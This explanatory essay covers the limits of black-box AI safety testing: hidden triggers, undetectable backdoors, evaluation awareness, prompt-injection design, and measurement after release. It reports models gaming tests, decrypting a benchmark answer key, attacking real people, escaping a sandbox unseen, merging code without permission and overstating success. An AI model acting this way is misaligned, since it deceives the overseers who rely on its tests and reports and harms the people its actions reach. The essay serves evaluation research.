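These were new scenarios, not the test items, so the low rate may well be accurate for dilemmas of that kind. But the training didn't reduce misbehaviour in audits that used different situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without greatly reducing it. A much smaller set of examples, in which the model advises a *user* facing a dilemma, lowered the test score just as far and also improved the results of an audit. After training on one kind of failure, a developer therefore needs new prompts of that kind to check the repair, and other kinds of prompt to check whether the improvement carries over.

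### Are percentages the wrong tool for security?

Some security specialists think a success rate is the wrong thing to measure. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (simonw, 2025), the programmer Simon Willison objects to products that claim to stop 95% of attacks, because in web security "95% is very much a failing grade". An attacker can keep trying until an attack gets through. Willison favours designs that make the harmful action impossible. An agent that can read untrusted text, access private data and send messages out is dangerous, so the designer should remove at least one of these abilities.

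Ordinary code can enforce such limits whatever the model writes. In one design that Willison describes, the agent has to choose its actions before it reads anything untrusted. If a user asks it to email today's schedule to a manager, a hostile calendar entry can't change the recipient, but it can still change the text of the email, so someone still has to assess that risk.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a bound against a specified attacker could inform a decision about release. Their attacker is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer pays skilled testers to get past the safeguards and records how long each harmful request takes them. Experts estimate how many people would make such an attempt each year, how long they would persist, and how their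 chance of success grows with time. The expected harm per year is then

attempts per year × harm per success × average chance of success.

Suppose there are 100 attempts a year. Half last three months and have a 2% chance of success if the model has no safeguards, and half last six months and have a 10% chance. That gives six expected successes. If getting past the safeguards takes half of each attacker's time, the six-month attackers have only three months left for the rest of the work, so their chance falls to 2%. If the three-month attackers' chance falls to 0.2%, the expected number of successes drops to 1.1. The developer subtracts the number expected without any AI model to find how much risk the model adds.

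The developer also has to keep testing after release, because new attack methods spread. Clymer and colleagues ran a simulation, with example values, in which the safeguards suddenly stopped working. The risk took three months to cross the acceptable limit, and their plan gives the developer one month to respond. They also keep the testers' prompts out of training, except in the routine repairs that would follow the discovery of any attack, so that the safeguards don't become fitted to one team's attacks.

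They describe the calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and it is hard to justify where a few answers can do serious damage. The calculation also depends on each attempt being slow and costly. If an attempt costs almost nothing, even a success rate of 1 in 10,000 gives an attacker 100 successes in a million tries, and Willison's objection holds. David C recommends fixed limits on what a system can do, but expects some risk from hostile instructions to remain. He argues that an organisation that can't tolerate that risk may have chosen a task unsuited to a language model.

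## Can black-box testing catch a model that behaves differently when tested?

The hardest case for a tester is a model that fails under a condition that is rare in tests but common in use. This condition is called a *trigger*, and users can meet it without an attacker searching for failures. A trigger can be innocent. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose makers tested it on few snowy roads and whose owner drives only where it snows. The trigger can also be a sign that the model is in real use, in which case the failures disappear during testing.

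### Two models that a test can't tell apart

Let e be the probability that a test input contains the trigger, and d the probability that an input in real use does. Let L be the amount by which the trigger raises the expected loss. If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, L is the increase in the failure probability.

Srivastava compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically unless the trigger is present. Their true risks in use differ by dL. A tester draws m inputs at random from the test distribution, sees the answers and estimates the risk. The lower bound on the error takes five steps:

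1. The probability that none of the m inputs contains the trigger is (1 − e)^m.
2. In that case, both models give any set of answers with the same probability. The tester's estimate, r, therefore can't depend on which model it is.
3. The two true risks are dL apart, so r is at least dL/2 away from one of them.
4. If a coin toss decides which model the tester gets, there is an even chance that it is the one for which r is wrong by at least dL/2. The average error is therefore at least ½ × (dL/2) × (1 − e)^m.
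5. The error on the worse of the two models is at least as large as the average over both.

So for any method of estimation, the expected error in the worst case is at least

(dL/4) × (1 − e)^m.

Suppose the trigger appears in 1 test input in a million and 1 real input in 100, and always causes a failure. After 100,000 tests, the bound is about 0.0023, while the true added risk is either 0 or 0.01. A slightly more careful argument doubles the bound to about 0.0045. Step 4 counted only one of the distances from r to the two possible true risks, but the two distances add up to at least dL, so their average is at least dL/2. A tester who ran no tests and always answered 0.005 would never be wrong by more than 0.005, so the 100,000 tests were almost useless.

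| Tests | Chance of seeing no trigger | Srivastava's lower bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90% | 0.0023 |
| 1 million | 37% | 0.00092 |
| 3 million | 5% | 0.00012 |
| 10 million | 0.005% | 0.0000001 |

The bound becomes small once m is a few times 1/e, because by then the test has probably included the trigger. Srivastava states that seeing the trigger with probability 1 − η requires at least ln(1/η)/e queries, but the proof shows only that this many are enough. For rare triggers, the formula nearly matches the earlier calculation for clean tests. If half of all inputs contain the trigger, the formula gives six queries at 95% confidence, but five are enough.

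### Testers who choose their queries

The derivation assumes random draws. A tester who suspects that snow causes trouble can test in snow, and its rarity in the original test then no longer matters. Srivastava therefore needs a better-hidden trigger to get a bound for testers who choose each query after seeing the earlier answers.

In this construction, a random function gives every possible input a number between 0 and 1, and the unsafe model fails on inputs whose number is below e. Whatever new input the tester picks, its number is still random, so it has a chance e of being a trigger. The chance of hitting any trigger in m queries is at most m × e, and the worst-case error is at least

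(eL/4) × (1 − me).

With the numbers from the example, this bound is about 0.0000002, roughly 10,000 times smaller than the bound for random draws. The formula no longer includes the probability d, because a trigger scattered at random over all inputs covers, on average, a fraction e of *any* distribution, including real use, so the two models' risks differ by only eL on average. This construction can't prove a stronger bound, but a tester who chooses queries may still do badly. The proof also assumes that the tester's queries make up a negligible share of real use. That is reasonable for free text, but not for a system that accepts only a few hundred different inputs, because a tester could try them all.

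Secret information restores the large gap. Srivastava uses a *trapdoor one-way function*, f, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret key. Each input has two parts, x and y, and the trigger is present if f(y) = x. In the test, both parts are random strings of n bits, so they match with probability 1 in 2ⁿ. In use, someone with the key draws x and uses the key to find a matching y. Every real input then contains the trigger, so d is 1. A tester without the key can't find a match in a reasonable computing time, assuming that such functions exist. Cryptographers generally believe they do, but nobody has proved it.

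The argument also requires that the tester be unable to compute f in the *forward* direction. Otherwise the tester could pick any y, calculate f(y) and send the two together, which would set off the trigger. Srivastava states that the result fails without this condition. But if the model and its operator share a secret that the tester lacks, the argument doesn't seem to need a one-way function. A random 128-bit password that the operator adds to every real prompt would also work. A tester who made a billion guesses would have about a 3 in 10³⁰ chance of finding it, whether or not one-way functions exist.

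### Backdoors that nobody can find

An older result avoids this condition. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, show how a dishonest supplier can add a hidden trigger, or backdoor, to any machine learning model by using a digital signature scheme. Anyone who has the public key can check such a signature, but only the holder of the private key can produce one. The altered model behaves normally unless the input carries a valid signature. A tester who knows how the check works still can't pass it, whereas in Srivastava's construction a tester who could compute f would win. (Srivastava describes the 2022 backdoors as built from pseudorandom functions, but the black-box version uses signatures.)

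Goldwasser and colleagues also show that, for some algorithms that learn from randomly generated features, the supplier can plant a backdoor that is undetectable even to a tester with the full architecture, weights and training data. The supplier only needs to tamper with the random numbers used in training. Large language models don't learn this way, so this result doesn't directly apply to them, but it does rule out a general guarantee that inspecting a model's weights will reveal every backdoor.

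In both constructions, someone deliberately builds the trigger, and someone supplies the matching key when the model is used. Ordinary users don't attach signatures to their questions. A developer who buys a model from an untrusted supplier has good reason to worry about such triggers, but they are a poor description of a model that picked up bad behavior in training.

### Do real models have such triggers?

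Srivastava acknowledges that the theorems concern worst-case models and don't imply that typical trained models behave this way. But a language model can distinguish tests from use without cryptography. If tests look artificial, the trigger can be any input that looks real.

Williams and colleagues used a judge to tell tests from real use, and its results give an idea of e and d for such a trigger. A model that misbehaved whenever this judge would classify its input as real use would have a d of about 0.95 and an e of up to 0.011. If e were 0.011, about 270 tests would have a 95% chance of exposing the model, which is very far from the cryptographic case. But in some test sets the judge classified nothing as real use, so e could be zero there.

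A more cautious model would be harder to catch. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) discusses *deployment awareness*, in which a model with bad intentions behaves as if it is being tested unless it is certain that it isn't. Such a model would pass up many chances to misbehave in real use, so d would be lower too, but a merely realistic test would not make it misbehave.

There is plenty of evidence that current models think about being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) summarised its tests of unreleased models in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In one test, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. Chow (2026),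 in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, the testing company Apollo Research saw so much awareness of being tested in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

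In the lower bound, though, all of this concerns e and d. If a model recognises every test but behaves the same anyway, L is zero, and so is the bound. A model that raises the possibility of a test in 96% of runs hasn't necessarily concluded that it is in one, and might raise it in real use too. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls the property that matters *evaluation invariance*, which means that the model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is in a test.

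### Does noticing a test change what the model does?

To measure L, a researcher has to change the model's belief about being tested and keep everything else the same. One way is to edit the model's written reasoning. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights September 25* describes researchers doing this with OpenAI reasoning models and counting *covert actions*, such as secretly breaking a rule. Another way is to add a sentence to the prompt. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a sentence stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

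| Experiment | Bad behaviour with less sign of a test | Bad behaviour with more sign of a test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models, removing awareness from the reasoning | 24.2% | 13.2% |
| OpenAI models, adding awareness to the reasoning | 24.5% | 18.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, adding a line to the prompt | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, adding a line to the prompt | 34% | 7% |

If Fable 5.2 recognized every test and never mistook real use for one, a tester would measure a rate of 7% when the rate in use was 34%. But peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative. The comparison comes from a single environment that was already an obvious trap, and being told about a test may have a different effect from noticing one.

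In other experiments the effect is absent or goes the other way. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models on long tasks in which an agent runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six made the right decision less often in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use, so the tests made the models look worse than they were. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated had no significant effect. Telling it the purpose of the evaluation raised its success rate if the stated purpose was right and lowered it if the stated purpose was wrong. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. A model's beliefs about the purpose of a test may therefore matter more than whether it believes it is being tested.

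A model can also behave worse because it believes it is being tested. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people, so the belief may have been partly an excuse. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

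Awareness of being tested can also distort tests of ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a model that was supposed to find obscure facts on the web, but worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. This behaviour would not appear in ordinary use, where there is no answer key.

A model may behave differently when tested because it is scheming, hiding its aims until nobody is checking. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) suggests that models may instead be trying to give researchers what they seem to want. Models trained to be more sycophantic became better at spotting signs of a test. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, pushing the internal activations towards sycophancy raised evaluation awareness about as much as pushing them towards scheming. A scheming model is more dangerous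 in use than in tests, while a sycophantic one may misbehave in a test because researchers seem to want it to.

There is little public evidence on L for the newest models. cheema notes that Anthropic's safety report on Mythos 5.2 looks for a link between test awareness and behaviour. An investigator with interpretability tools examined transcripts of automated audits, and a judge decided that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of them, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema reads the report as giving almost no estimate of how large the effect was or whether it made the model look better or worse.

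In the experiments in the table, models failed at different rates depending on whether they noticed a test. The differences ranged from a few percentage points to a factor of five. A fivefold difference is serious for a developer who wants to publish a failure rate, but such a model still fails often enough in tests for a tester to see it. None of the experiments found a model that behaves perfectly when it notices a test and badly when it doesn't. They can't rule one out, because they would have missed any kind of failure that occurs only in real use.

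### Making tests look like real use

More realistic tests raise e, the chance that a test input triggers the behavior that real use would trigger. If realism raises e from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, about 3,000 tests are as likely to trigger that behavior at least once as 3 million were before.

Black-box testing can still work if the model recognizes most tests as tests. Suppose a model mistakes 10% of tests for real use and behaves perfectly in the rest. To show that it fails less than once in 1,000 times when it believes the situation is real, the tester needs about 30,000 tests without a failure, instead of the 3,000 that would be enough if the model mistook every test for real use. Running that many is feasible, but the tester has to know that the share is 10%, and the tests the model mistakes for real use may differ from the ones that matter most.

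Replaying real conversations is one way to make tests of chat models realistic. For agents, UK AISI built a simulated workplace in which the model appears to be a coding agent at an AI company. Models considered that they might be in a test substantially less often there than in Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool for automated audits. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in a similar setting for sabotage of safety research, and separately checked whether they could tell evaluation from deployment when asked to. The second check matters because a model may be able to recognise a test without mentioning it.

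Writing "this is real" into the prompt is not a substitute for a realistic test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studied a model trained to produce a particular marker when it judged that it was being tested. Stating that the scenario was not an evaluation nearly eliminated the marker, but stating that the model was in deployment had a much weaker effect. The second statement didn't rule out a test, because a model can be evaluated while it is deployed.

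Brazilek and Ornament suggest reducing d instead, by making real use look more like a test. A model that misbehaves only when it is sure it is in real use would then rarely misbehave. The lower bound would also shrink, because it is proportional to d. They offer this as an idea for discussion, and it could backfire with a model like Mythos 5, which attacked people it took for simulations.

### Looking inside the model

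A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations and predicts, for example, whether the model is treating its input as a test. Using a probe goes beyond black-box testing, but it can detect test awareness that the model never writes down. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that researchers using internal methods saw Mythos recognise tests and adjust its behaviour without any sign of this in its reasoning.

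Srivastava calculates how many samples a tester with a probe would need. Let γ be the share of triggers that the probe flags minus the share of other inputs that it flags. To estimate the risk in use to within an error a, except with probability η, the theorem asks for

m ≥ [18 / (γ² × a²)] × ln(12/η)

samples from real use, and as many from the test distribution. For a probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, γ is 0.8. An error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence then takes about 1.5 million samples of each.

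This remedy helps less than it seems to, because it requires samples from real use, which a tester doesn't have before release. A tester who had them could grade the model's answers directly and, by Hoeffding's inequality, reach the same precision with 18,445 samples and no probe. If the samples come from a substitute for real use, distribution shift adds further error.

The correction behind the theorem also gives wrong estimates when triggers are rare. It combines the average loss on flagged inputs with the average loss on unflagged ones, but doesn't account for how few of the flagged inputs are really triggers. With the same probe, if 1% of inputs are triggers on which the model always fails, and it never fails otherwise, the true risk is 1%, but the formula converges on about −0.8% as the tester collects more samples.

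Probes seem more useful for experiments than for estimating a rate. A researcher can find the activation direction that corresponds to "this is a test", suppress it, and rerun the same test to see whether the model behaves worse. That measures L without any samples from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which such interventions weakened test-aware behaviour and shifted a model's outputs towards those seen in deployment. It also cites a warning that a probe may be responding to a prompt's format rather than to any belief about tests. If so, suppressing that direction would change nothing, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the model is evaluation-invariant. In the model trained to produce a marker, steering the activations worked less well than changing the prompt.

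Outside testers usually can't do any of this, because they can only send prompts. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluation awareness is a reason to give them access to model internals.

### Measuring after release

A random sample of real use contains the trigger about as often as real use does. In the earlier example, where 1 real input in 100 contains the trigger, a random sample of 299 real conversations has a 95% chance of including it at least once. Reaching the same chance before release would have taken 3 million tests. No other remedy is nearly as effective. Sampling real use also works for cryptographic triggers, because whoever holds the key has to use it on the live system.

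*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) shows that such measurements are practical. A team at the research organisation Transluce examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, taken from a public dataset and the team's own work. Severe cases of evading oversight and of overstating success each occurred in around 2% of sessions. In some sessions, the agent merged code without permission or claimed an approval that it didn't have. With that many sessions, the sampling error is only about 0.3 percentage points, but the sessions may not resemble how other companies use coding agents.

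The failures in such a sample have already happened to somebody. A developer can limit the damage by releasing to a few users first. That is reasonable for a failure like overstated success, but much less so for one that could be catastrophic the first time it happens.

Measuring failures after release also depends on recognising them. In AISI's December tests of attempts to break out of a weakly protected simulated sandbox, the monitor had access only to the model's actions. 凤凰网 reports that Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs, but escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs where it did try, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Reading the model's reasoning helps, but OpenAI has found that agents write noticeably less of it once they learn they are being monitored.

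A trigger can also be rare in the first weeks of use and common later, for instance if a model behaves well until it has access to a payment system. The early sample then serves as the test, with its own small e, and the lower bound applies in the same way.
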